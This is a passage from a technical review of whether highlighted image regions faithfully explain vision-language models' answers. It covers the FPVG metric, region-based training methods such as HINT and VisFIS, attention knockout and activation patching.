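None of these scores involves changing the model's input, so they can't show whether a region influenced the answer. Reich and colleagues turned their definition of visual grounding into a metric that does, called Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG). Let $\hat a_{\text{all}}$ be the model's answer when it receives all the detected objects, $\hat a_{\text{rel}}$ its answer with only the relevant ones, and $\hat a_{\text{irrel}}$ its answer with only the irrelevant ones. For question $j$,

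$$\mathrm{FPVG}_j = \big(\hat a_{j,\text{all}} = \hat a_{j,\text{rel}}\big) \wedge \big(\hat a_{j,\text{all}} \neq \hat a_{j,\text{irrel}}\big)$$

A question passes if both conditions hold, whether or not the answer is correct. A model's score is the percentage of questions that pass. On GQA, a detected box counts as relevant if its overlap with an annotated object is above 0.5, and as irrelevant if it covers no more than a quarter of any annotated object. Boxes in between appear in neither restricted input. With the detector used for most models, images had an average of 91 boxes, 5 of them relevant and 62 irrelevant.

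| Model | Accuracy, all objects | Accuracy, relevant only | Accuracy, irrelevant only | Questions passing FPVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 57.99% | 58.51% | 44.32% | 25.44% |
| Up-Down trained with HINT | 57.95% | 57.88% | 42.98% | 26.03% |
| OSCAR+ | 69.96% | 71.79% | 50.24% | 26.37% |
| Up-Down trained with VisFIS | 60.01% | 63.71% | 43.25% | 32.58% |
| Up-Down with OSCAR+'s box features | 64.81% | 68.28% | 43.00% | 33.19% |
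| VLR | 57.39% | 61.29% | 35.99% | 36.23% |

OSCAR+ is a transformer pretrained on several collections of images and text. VLR, from the same group as the metric, translates the question into a program and uses fixed rules to retrieve the answer from a list of detected objects. HINT and VisFIS are training methods that use regions people mark.

OSCAR+'s accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than Up-Down's, but its pass rate on the grounding test was only one point higher. When both models used the same box features, Up-Down passed more often, so OSCAR+'s pretraining seems to have improved accuracy without improving grounding. Results from different features are harder to compare because, as Reich and colleagues warn, changing the detector changes which objects count as relevant and which questions enter the test.

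Only about 27% of Up-Down's correct answers passed. On a smaller GQA split, its pass rate was 17.5% under both conditions and 77.56% when the only requirement was that the answer stay the same for the relevant objects. Most failures therefore occurred because the model gave the same answer when it received only irrelevant objects.

Such a failure can be misleading. The mug example fails because the model still answers "red", with a probability of 0.55, when it sees only C and D. But the model may well have used A when it had the whole picture, and the second mug supports the same answer once A is gone. Reich and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using the example of a question about the colour of a soccer player's jersey. The annotation may mark one player and leave teammates in the same jersey among the irrelevant objects, which makes the result inaccurate.

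Yes/no questions raise a similar problem, because a model with no useful evidence still has to choose one of the two answers and will often repeat its original one by chance. FPVG also records only changes of answer, so the fall from 0.80 to 0.55 in the mug example does not count.

A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure, although some passes may occur only because an input with most boxes missing is unfamiliar to the model. When a picture contains two similar objects, recolouring one is more informative than removing it, because the new answer can show which one the model used.

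These figures all come from models that receive detected boxes, so they don't indicate how a current VLM would score. The metric works for any model whose input divides into units, and could be computed for a VLM by hiding pixels or removing visual tokens. VISTAQA's joint score covers current VLMs, but it checks the answer and the mask without testing whether the region in the mask influenced the answer.

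### Training a model on human regions

A model that makes too little use of the relevant regions can be trained with the regions people mark. Researchers have tested this mainly on VQA-CP, a rearrangement of the VQA data in which the common answers differ between training and test. For questions that begin "What sport", the most common answer might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. A model that relies on the language prior from its training data should therefore do badly. VQA-CPv2 is the version built from VQA v2.

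The obvious method is to train the attention weights to match the human maps. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried this with Up-Down in *Taking a HINT*, and accuracy on VQA-CP went from 39.49% to 39.37%. They argue that the layers after the attention step can still ignore the image. Up-Down's attention weights also poorly reflected how much each box influenced the answer. Their rank correlation with the effect of masking each box was 0.10, compared with 0.48 for gradients.

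Their method, HINT, therefore trains the gradients. It begins by turning the human heatmap into one score per box. If $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the heatmap's average values inside and outside box $k$, the score is

$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

A box with averages of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside gets 0.75. The model's own importance score for the box, $\alpha_k$, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers in the box's vector. HINT uses the correct answer even when the model prefers another, because there are no human maps for wrong answers. It then finds all pairs of boxes that the two sets of scores put in a different order and adds up the gaps:

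$$L = \sum_{(k,m)\ \text{misordered}} |\alpha_k - \alpha_m| \;+\; \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

The last term is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model accurate. Suppose the human scores rank the regions A, B, C, D, and the model's importance scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The model scores B 0.3 higher than A and C 0.1 higher than A, so the penalty is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Reducing the penalty requires gradients of gradients, and the updates reach every layer from the attention step to the classifier.

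With human maps for about 6% of the questions, HINT raised Up-Down's accuracy on VQA-CP to 46.73%. Accuracy on the VQA v2 validation set rose from 62.85% to 63.38%. The rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the model had become "right for the right reasons". Their results by question type give some reason to doubt this. Accuracy rose by 22 points on yes/no questions, fell by about one point on number questions, and rose by only 3 points on the rest.

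SCR, which Wu and Mooney introduced the same year, only needs the boxes to be divided into influential and non-influential ones. It penalises the model if a non-influential box has a higher gradient score for the correct answer than an influential box. It also penalises the model if the box that matters most for the correct answer has an even higher score for a wrong answer, for example if mug A scores 0.2 for the correct answer, "red", and 0.5 for "blue".

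### Similar gains from irrelevant and random regions

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated this training with irrelevant regions and with random ones. They fine-tuned a trained Up-Down model with HINT on the questions with human heatmaps, and with SCR on the questions with written human explanations. For the irrelevant regions, they replaced every human score $s$ with $1 - s$, so the training favoured the regions that people had found least important. For the random regions, they drew each score at random, either once or anew in each pass through the data. The table gives average accuracy on VQA-CPv2 over five runs.

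| Regions used | HINT, training set | HINT, test set | SCR, training set | SCR, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Up-Down) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

All versions gained 8 to 9 points on the test set. The choice of regions changed the result by at most 0.2 points, and the differences were not statistically significant. The HINT model trained on human regions and those trained on the wrong regions were both right or both wrong on 90–92% of questions.

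Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's lower accuracy on the training set. The extra penalty keeps the model from fitting the training answers so closely, which weakens its language priors. In VQA-CPv2, "no" is more common than "yes" in training and less common in the test, so a model that only loses its preference for "no" will improve. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and human regions, and to 74.7% with SCR and random regions. On questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers, accuracy went from 47.2% to 47.5% with the HINT version and to 45.1% with the SCR version. On VQA v2, where the same priors help in both training and the test, every version did worse than plain Up-Down.

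That last result differs from the small gain that Selvaraju's group reported on VQA v2 because the fine-tuning data was different. Shrestha and colleagues also found small gains when they fine-tuned on the entire training set, but accuracy dropped when they used only the questions with human regions.

They then removed the regions altogether. Their alternative adds a term that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, including the correct one:

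$$L = \mathrm{BCE}\big(P, A_{\text{correct}}\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(P, \mathbf{0}\big)$$

Here $P$ contains the model's scores for all the answers, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for models that score each answer separately. Applying this to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave 48.9% accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 test set, about the same as HINT and SCR.

HINT did bring the model's gradients somewhat closer to human maps. On VQA-CPv2, the rank correlation between the two was 0.102 when HINT was trained on human regions, compared with 0.011 for plain Up-Down and at most 0.057 when HINT was trained on the wrong regions. But this improvement in plausibility did not cause the rise in accuracy. It was also small, since the box with the highest gradient score was among the three most relevant boxes for only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers.

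### A method that fails with random regions

Ying and colleagues accepted the random-region control and looked for a training method that would pass it. Their method, VisFIS, adds four requirements to the ordinary loss:

- The model should answer correctly when it receives only the relevant boxes.
- When it receives only irrelevant boxes, it should spread its probability evenly over the answers.
- The importance scores of irrelevant boxes should be close to zero.
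- The importance scores of all the boxes should be proportional to the human scores.

The table shows Up-Down's accuracy on test questions with different answer frequencies from the training questions.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.80% | 31.80% | 28.76% |
| With random boxes removed | 39.08% | 31.65% | 29.34% |
| HINT | 37.96% | 31.99% | 27.38% |
| VisFIS, human regions | 43.78% | 34.88% | 31.21% |
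| VisFIS, random regions | 33.28% | 29.93% | 27.51% |

VisFIS also improved accuracy on questions with the usual answer frequencies. HINT brought no significant gain on any of the three datasets, which agrees with what Shrestha's group found.

The random regions are a weaker control here than in the earlier experiment. VisFIS with random regions trains the model to answer from boxes that may lack the evidence, so its accuracy unsurprisingly fell below that of ordinary training. Removing random boxes during training is a better comparison, because it also teaches the model to handle incomplete input. VisFIS outperformed it by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.2 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. For LXMERT, VisFIS gained only about one point over ordinary training on CLEVR-XAI.

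These gains did not come from more plausible highlights overall. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the human scores fell from 0.29 with ordinary training to 0.23 with VisFIS. Across models, average plausibility and accuracy correlated only weakly (0.14).

Ying and colleagues grouped 4 million predictions on CLEVR-XAI by how faithful their explanations were, measured by comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap, to find out when plausibility matters. For the most faithful explanations, the estimated chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% when the explanation was least plausible to about 90% when it was most plausible. For the least faithful, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy. A highlight on the right object is therefore a reason to trust an answer only if the highlight is also faithful.

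They note that this relationship is not necessarily causal. Confidence might explain part of it, because an answer's probability can fall a long way only if it starts high, so high comprehensiveness might partly reflect high confidence. The 12.5% and 90% are also the ends of fitted curves for computer-generated scenes, so the contrast may be smaller on photographs.

Reich and colleagues found a related pattern on GQA. When the answer frequencies stayed the same, Up-Down correctly answered about 57% of the questions that passed FPVG and 53% of those that failed. When the frequencies changed, the figures were 44% and 30%. Grounding seems to matter more when the language prior no longer helps.

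Average scores for a whole model are less useful for predicting this. Ying and colleagues compared about 100 Up-Down models and found that accuracy on ordinary test questions had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy after answer frequencies changed. Adding three measures of how the models handle relevant and irrelevant boxes did not improve the prediction (0.852). They no longer recommend using these measures to predict how well a model will generalise.

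### Missing objects and loose matching

A later objection is that the detected regions often lack the information needed to answer the question. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the detected boxes contained all the relevant information for only 30% of their GQA training questions. In the other 70%, the detector had missed or misidentified at least one relevant object, so the model couldn't learn to use it.

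The usual way of matching boxes with human regions added another error because it compares only their positions. A box can overlap an annotated cow while its vector describes something else. Matching by position gave an average of 5.4 relevant boxes per question. When Reich and Schultz also required the object's name and attributes to match, only 2.6 remained, so more than half of the boxes matched by position had the wrong content.

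To check the content, Reich and Schultz replaced the usual box vectors with word vectors for each object's name and attributes, and its coordinates. For training, they corrected misidentified objects and added missing ones from the annotations. The test images kept the detector's errors, but they also reported results for the test questions where the detector had found all the evidence. The table gives the change in Up-Down's accuracy on those questions, in percentage points, when the answer frequencies differed from those in training. Each change is relative to a model trained on the same objects without the method.

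| Method | Detected objects, matched by position | Corrected objects, matched by content |
|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +1.68 | +6.30 |
| Attention alignment | −0.67 | +3.63 |
| SCR | +0.21 | +1.80 |
| HINT | −1.09 | +1.63 |

Even attention alignment, which had seemed useless in earlier work, now helped. But correcting the objects, which raised plain Up-Down from 55.92% to 62.54%, mattered at least as much as any of the methods.

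A further comparison indicates which methods depend on the exact regions. With corrected objects in both cases, VisFIS reached 68.84% when the boxes were matched by content and 66.40% when they were matched by position. Attention alignment reached 66.17% and 63.99%, respectively. For HINT and SCR, the difference was less than one point, so the evidence that they learn from the regions remains weak.

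The corrections brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT. The annotations for its photographs name only 80 types of object, and many of its questions require common sense, which makes it harder to decide which objects are relevant. Reich and Schultz recommend GQA for this kind of analysis. Their corrections require annotations of each photograph's contents, so they are a way to study these methods but not yet a practical way to train a VQA model.

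### What the exchange settles

The dispute lasted partly because its main test doesn't require grounding. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that if a test did require it, models should almost never answer correctly without it. On a GQA split with changed answer frequencies, Up-Down answered 44.60% of the questions correctly, but on 29.66% of all questions it was correct and failed FPVG. These make up two thirds of its correct answers. Some will be cases like the two red mugs, but a model can evidently do fairly well on such a test without relying on the relevant objects.

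Their proposed replacement, GQA-AUG, keeps the question and changes the object. If the answer was "cat", they rewrite the box's content as a dog and expect the answer "dog". Up-Down answered 40.09% of the original questions and 16.27% of the altered versions correctly. After training on corrected objects, it answered 41.67% of the originals and 64.36% of the altered versions correctly. In both cases, it answered fewer than 4% of the altered versions correctly while failing FPVG. The altered versions can be easier than the originals because the rewritten boxes contain no detector errors. For a VLM, the equivalent would be to edit the object in the photograph.

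Higher accuracy on VQA-CPv2 is not evidence that a model has learned to use human regions. Shrestha's group showed this directly for HINT and SCR, and the later work does not overturn it. Human regions can still help, since VisFIS beat its controls on three datasets. The gains were modest with ordinary detected boxes and much larger when the boxes had the right content. It is unclear whether the gains carry over to VLMs and to questions without a clear set of relevant objects, because these experiments used Up-Down and LXMERT and worked best on GQA.

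Like training on masked images, training on human regions produces a new model and doesn't explain the baseline. The new model's highlights may match human regions better only because the training rewarded that match, so the highlights still need a deletion test.

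## From the highlighted region to the reasoning behind the answer

A highlight that passes a deletion test marks a region that influenced the answer, but many computations can depend on the same region. The model may have used the mug and the laptop as the question requires, or it may have produced "red" in some less reliable way.

### One map for several computations

Suppose the desk has only one mug, to the left of the laptop, and a model is asked "Is the mug left of the laptop?" and "Is the mug right of the laptop?" A model that compares positions needs both objects to answer either question. Removing either object should lower the score of "yes" for the first question and of "no" for the second, so the two highlights can be identical even though the answers are opposite. A map cannot show the direction of the comparison, which determines the answer.

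Running more deletions doesn't show which reasoning procedure a model used. Suppose one procedure for the first question compares horizontal positions and gives "yes" a score of 0.9 if the mug is further left. Another gives "yes" 0.9 whenever the picture contains a mug and a laptop, wherever they are. Both give 0.5 if either object is missing. Deleting different combinations of $n$ regions can produce $2^n$ images, and the two procedures give the same scores on all of them. Occlusion, random masks and optimised masks will therefore produce the same map for both procedures, and both will pass the same deletion tests by the same margin. Their scores differ only if the mug and the laptop swap places, which deleting regions can't make them do.

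Asking the reversed question is a simple way to detect the second procedure, which would answer "yes" both times. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check with pairs of photographs that differed by one edit, such as a recoloured object. They asked each model whether the two pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easiest pairs and 22.8% of the hardest. Even if its highlights cover the edited object well, a model that contradicts itself can't have compared the pictures correctly both times.

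A map also doesn't show which property of the highlighted object the model used. "What colour is the mug?", "What is the mug made of?" and "Is the mug full?" all depend on roughly the same pixels. If the model answers the first question with the colour of the coffee in the mug, the highlight will still look right.

Counting questions require a model to combine information from several regions. For "How many mugs are on the desk?", a highlight on two mugs is consistent with a model that counts them and with one that answers "two" whenever it detects more than one. To count correctly, the model must also rule out a third mug elsewhere in the image. But deleting an empty part of the desk leaves the answer at "two", so a deletion map omits most of the area the model has to check.

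Questions about absence are the extreme case because no highlight can pass a deletion test. If the model correctly answers "no" to "Is there a cat on the desk?", deleting any part of the photograph won't add a cat, so the score for "no" should barely change and the right map is flat. This holds even if the model used the whole desk to answer. Attention weights will still produce a map, and it may well have a bright spot.

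### Tokens that hold information about other places

In a VLM, a visual token's position is not a reliable guide to its content, as *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) showed for left-right questions. The argument so far has assumed that a highlighted unit at least contains information about its own place in the image, and this finding challenges that assumption.

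Their simplest images contain three coloured squares in a row, and the model has to name the colour of the square to the left or right of another. Suppose red is on the left, blue is on the right, and the correct answer is "red". In a second image, red and blue are swapped. The experimenters replaced the red square's tokens in the first image with the red square's tokens from the second, where red is on the right, and did the same for blue. Each position keeps its colour, but its tokens now come from a square on the opposite side. If the model takes the order of the squares from these tokens, it should now answer "blue".

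In Qwen2-VL-7B, where each square covers four of the image's 144 tokens, this swap did not reliably change the answer. When Cui and colleagues also swapped the strip of empty background in line with each square, the answer switched to "blue". Four other VLMs behaved similarly. The answer changed to the colour that the swapped order predicts, which a general disturbance from replacing more tokens would not explain.

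The squares' own tokens do contain information about order. Cui and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, to tell from a square's tokens whether the square was first, second or third. The probe was almost always right, but it also gave consistent results on strips of the background aligned with the squares. As with the two red mugs, changing one source of the information has little effect while another is intact.

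The language model can also work out the order itself. To test this, the team replaced each square's tokens with those from an image of a square of that colour alone in the centre, and replaced the background tokens with those from an empty image. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33.3% expected from guessing. After these replacements, swapping only the squares' tokens did flip the answers, in layers 11 to 20. The model can therefore reach the same correct answer from the same pixels by two different mechanisms, and a map drawn on the photograph would not distinguish them.

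Such exact swaps aren't possible in natural photographs, so for photographs from COCO the team instead added the probe's directions to all the visual tokens, which should strengthen the order information from the encoder. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's wrong answers about spatial relations, compared with 13.1% for random directions. The team chose how strongly to add the directions separately for each question, which inflates both figures, but the difference is still large.

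A token map that highlights an empty part of the desk may therefore be faithful, although a viewer would dismiss it as noise. A map confined to the mug and the laptop would look better but might miss much of what the model used. Deletion tests avoid this problem if they cover pixels before the image enters the encoder.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

Even if the highlighted region doesn't reveal the reasoning, the shape of the heatmap might indicate whether the reasoning went well. Many people trust an answer more when the heatmap is concentrated on one spot. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this trust is justified for LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

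Mann and colleagues averaged each layer's attention over all heads and all answer tokens, kept the patches that held the top 30% of the attention, and counted the separate clusters. Over 3,090 questions, the number of clusters beyond the first had a correlation of 0.001 with whether the answer was correct, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.036. The entropy of the map, which is higher when attention is more spread out, was also nearly uncorrelated with correctness, at −0.012. Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting features but doesn't show whether the model will interpret them correctly.

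The near-zero correlation is convincing evidence against using sharpness as a sign of reliability, but it doesn't show that the location of attention is uninformative. These measures count a tight cluster of attention as perfectly focused even when it is on the wrong object. The 3,090 questions also mix types for which sharpness means different things. In about 22% of LLaVA's correct answers on one benchmark, attention was scattered, mostly because the question concerned the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?" In about 15% of its errors, attention was concentrated on the right object. Sharpness could be mildly useful for one type of question and misleading for another, and averaging across types would hide both effects.

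Mann and colleagues don't report a control with random patches, which their masking result needs. Part of their 8.2-point loss from masking 30% of the patches probably comes from hiding any part of the image, whichever patches are chosen. As a rough comparison, *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) blacked out half of the image area in POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects in a picture, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 94% to 87%. Mann and colleagues found a somewhat larger loss from masking a smaller area, but the questions differed.

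*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlation, but this should count as the same result rather than a replication. The paper's nine authors include all seven from the first paper. Both papers use the same three models, code repository and 3,090 questions, and they report identical confidence intervals.

Both papers also include a stronger test, which the second describes in more detail. The researchers joined LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers into a list of 18,432 numbers and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether the answer was correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.956 for a probe on the model's internal vectors. Attention maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but not in a form a person could see in a heatmap.

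The figure for internal vectors is specific to the model and the benchmark, since the equivalent for PaliGemma was only 0.738. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* also lists the same three values (0.956, 0.738 and 0.971) for POPE, which has 1,000 yes/no questions, and for LLaVA-Bench, which has 90 open-ended ones. The repetition is probably an error, because the other paper gives 0.834 for PaliGemma on LLaVA-Bench. A probe can flag an answer as doubtful, but it doesn't explain the error by showing, for example, whether the model misread the mug or compared the wrong objects.

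### The right region and the wrong description

A model can produce a good map and still answer incorrectly. Mann and colleagues describe a photograph of a dog with a red collar on a surfboard. PaliGemma's attention formed a single compact spot on the dog, and the map was among the sharpest 15% in the dataset, yet the model answered "No" to "Is the dog wearing a collar?" But the probability of "No" was only 54.6%, so the score already showed that the answer was very uncertain, and the spot may not have distinguished the collar from the rest of the dog.

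In another case, LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 92% for an image with three baseball players, while its attention formed three clusters. Mann and colleagues take the three clusters as proof that the image encoder identified the three players. The number of clusters alone doesn't show that each one lay on a different player. If they did, the map would match the correct answer better than the model's answer, and the error would lie in a later step that no heatmap displays.

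Lv and colleagues found similar cases when they asked models to explain the differences between two photographs. Sometimes the attention map covered the edited object but the text gave it the wrong attribute. They call this perception-reasoning dissociation and interpret it as rationalisation, in which the model overrides evidence that it has perceived. The evidence doesn't establish this, because, as in the earlier cases where a model attended to the relevant evidence but answered wrongly, the model may have attended to the right place and failed to encode an attribute such as colour. They give examples of the pattern but don't count how often it occurs.

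The benchmark's "reasoning faithfulness" score compares the model's explanation with the actual edits. GLM-4.5V scored 58.3%, although it detected that something had changed in 92.5% of the pairs. The score measures whether the explanation is accurate, but an accurate explanation can still misrepresent how the model found the difference.

### Answers that survive without the object

A correct answer is equally weak evidence that the model reasoned from the object the question asks about. Lan and colleagues randomly removed visual tokens before they reached the language model. On POPE, removing 75% of the tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. They acknowledge that the encoder may already have mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens may still carry information about the missing ones, as we would expect from the experiments with coloured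 squares.

They therefore also edited the photographs. For questions about an object that was present, they blacked out its exact pixels, blacked out its whole bounding box, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model still answered that the object was there.

| Model | Original | Object's pixels black | Whole box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
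| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

Without an image, these models' accuracy on POPE was 50–57%, close to guessing. When they have an image, they often don't need the object itself. Lan and colleagues suggest that the surrounding scene supports the answer, so a baseball field may be enough for the model to report a baseball glove.

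The columns differ in how much they support this explanation. Blacking out only the glove's pixels leaves its outline visible, so the high rates in that column are unsurprising. The black box hides the outline, but the glove could still be behind it. Replacing the object gives the model direct evidence that something else is there, and most of the rates drop sharply. The remaining rates of 27–63% are the best evidence of reliance on context, although "yes" would still be correct for any photograph that contained a second example of the object.

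The team also measured the margin $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, which shrank after every edit, even though many answers stayed the same. So the object's region influenced the answer, and a highlight on it could pass a deletion test based on scores. But a reader who concluded that the model had recognised the glove might still be wrong, because the rest of the scene was enough for "yes".

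### Blocking attention and swapping activations

To find out what a model does with a region, researchers have to intervene inside the network. One method is attention blocking, also called attention knockout. Before the softmax, the experimenter adds $-\infty$ to the scores between chosen positions:

$$a_j = \operatorname{softmax}_j(s_j + m_j), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if position } j \text{ is blocked} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

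The blocked positions get a weight of zero, and the other weights grow so that the total is still one. In the mug example, blocking A changes the weights of B, C and D from 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 to about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The photograph stays the same. The experimenter can restrict the block to certain layers, certain words of the question or a certain stage of the answer. Restricting it in these ways shows when and through which tokens image information reaches the answer.

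The other method is activation swapping, usually called activation patching. Activations are the vectors inside the network. The experimenter runs the model on a second input $x'$, saves a vector $h_\ell(x')$ from layer $\ell$, and inserts it into a run on the original input $x$:

$$\hat{y} = f\big(x;\; h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell(x')\big)$$

If the two inputs differ in a known way, the new answer can show what the vector contained, as with the swaps of square tokens. Cui and colleagues also swapped the vector at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Suppose the correct square is the first one, red, in the original run and the third one, black, in the second run, and the third square of the original image is blue. If the vector inserted from the second run contains the position "third", the answer should become "blue", and if it contains the colour, the answer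 should become "black".

In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping this vector in layers 0–19 left the answer at "red". Swapping it in layers 20–22 changed the answer to "blue", and from layer 23 the answer became "black". The model evidently first determines which square the question is about and then retrieves its colour. People often hope a heatmap will reveal this kind of order in a computation. The finding required images in which the experimenters controlled every object, and it applies to questions about three shapes in a row.

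### When the model still needs the image

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used both methods to find where in an answer the model stops depending on the image. They mainly tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on computer-generated scenes, where they knew the colour, shape and position of every object, and on counting questions about photographs.

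The first experiment compared direct answers with answers that the model reasoned out in up to 120 words. For direct answers, blocking attention from the question's words to the image lowered accuracy if the block began before about layer 44 for the generated scenes or layer 24 for the photographs. Blocking attention from the answer positions to the image had no observed effect. The model had apparently extracted the relevant information from the image while processing the question.

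When the model reasoned in words, blocking the answer positions did lower accuracy. In the generated scenes, starting the block after 32 tokens lowered accuracy about two thirds as much as starting it near the beginning, and starting it after 64 tokens lowered accuracy only slightly. A region's influence therefore depends on when it is measured, and a single heatmap for the whole answer averages over these stages.

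A two-part task helps explain why the dependence fades. The first question asks which quarter of the scene contains the only yellow star, and the model's reply is "lower left". The second asks how many green objects that quarter contains. The first reply is correct but doesn't mention any colours, so the model still has to get them from the image. When Osaka and colleagues supplied a text listing all the objects with their colours, blocking the image no longer lowered accuracy. When they supplied a similar list without the colours, blocking the image still lowered it.

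They then let the model write its own reasoning and blocked the image either before or after the model had written the colours it needed. Blocking the image beforehand lowered accuracy, but there was no observed loss when it was blocked afterwards.

Blocking alone can't show whether the early loss came from missing information or from disrupting the network. The team therefore replaced the image tokens' stored keys and values (the vectors that attention matches and gathers) with those from a scene in which recoloured objects changed the correct count. Replacing them before the colours appeared in the text moved answers towards the new count, but replacing them afterwards had no observed effect. As controls, the team reinserted the image's own vectors, which reproduced the original text exactly, and recoloured an object outside the relevant quarter, which caused no clear loss of accuracy.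 The early answers evidently depended on the image's specific content.

It would be natural to conclude that the written colours had replaced the image. A further experiment shows that the text is only part of the explanation. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of an answer and fed the same words back to the model, either allowing the question's tokens to attend to the image or blocking them. They then blocked the image for the rest of the answer and compared the accuracy:

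| Question's access to the image when the model first wrote the 64 tokens | Access when the words were fed back | Accuracy with the image available afterwards | Accuracy with the image blocked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | 87% | 81% |
| Allowed | Blocked | 80% | 66% |
| Blocked | Allowed | 83% | 67% |
| Blocked | Blocked | 69% | 33% |

The visible text is identical in the first two rows, but the loss from blocking is 6 points in one and 14 in the other, so the model's internal vectors must hold image information that the text doesn't show. Someone reading the model's reasoning alongside a heatmap would still miss part of what supports the answer. A crop has a similar limit, since it can appear after the model has written its answer.

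The evidence that dependence drops after the colours appear comes from one model and one task. The second blocking point also comes later in the answer, when the model may already have settled on a count for other reasons. Osaka and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether writing the colours causes the drop.

### Limits of internal interventions

A model may still use the image to answer a question even when blocking some of its attention to the image has little effect. *Nüwa* (2026) reports that cutting attention from the last tokens to the image hardly affected VQA at any stage, while performance on the object-location benchmark RefCOCO fell to 2.01 when the block covered layers 8–15. The paper concludes that generating VQA answers depends minimally on vision, but the question's tokens could still gather image information and pass it on. *What's in the Image?* (2024) reports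 that the model still reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.4 when attention from the generated words to the image was blocked, but failed completely when attention from the prompt's words was blocked.

Information can also reach the answer position indirectly, through tokens such as punctuation. When *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked the answer position from attending to the question, accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532. Tokens between the question and the answer already contained information from the question, and the answer position could still attend to them. Image information could take a similar indirect route, so blocking a direct connection measures only what that connection adds to the information arriving by other routes.

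The opposite error is also possible. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that blocking a path measures how much the model degrades, but not whether the model normally uses that path. A backup may also take over only when the usual path is gone. Cui and colleagues found, for example, that the language model's own record of the order could flip answers only after they removed the order information from the encoder.

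Activation swaps give more specific results because each one tests whether the model switches to a particular new answer. But they need pairs of images that differ in exactly one respect, which are easy to generate for coloured squares but hard to obtain for a photograph of a desk. Combining vectors from two images may also put the network in a state that never occurs normally. Neither method works on a closed model, and both give results about positions, layers and averages over many questions. Someone with a single photograph and a single answer would have to design a new experiment.

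### What highlights can rule out

In spite of all this, a tested highlight can be evidence about reasoning, because it rules out some procedures. Take the original desk with two red mugs, and suppose that A is both the larger mug and the one next to the laptop. Three procedures would explain the answer "red", and each predicts a different pattern of answers when someone changes the picture:

| Procedure | A and C removed | A recoloured blue | A recoloured blue, laptop moved next to C |
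|---|---|---|---|
| Find the laptop and read the mug beside it | No mug to read | Blue | Red |
| Read the largest mug | No mug to read | Blue | Blue |
| Answer from the wording of the question | Red | Red | Red |

If "red" loses most of its probability when the mugs are deleted, the model isn't using the third procedure. Deleting the mugs can't distinguish between the first two procedures, because both depend on A, but moving the laptop can. A highlight helps to choose that edit by reducing the number of objects worth changing. A photograph of a real desk may contain thirty objects, too many to test every possible move. If a reliable highlight covers only the mugs and the laptop, a handful of edits will be enough to test the likely explanations.

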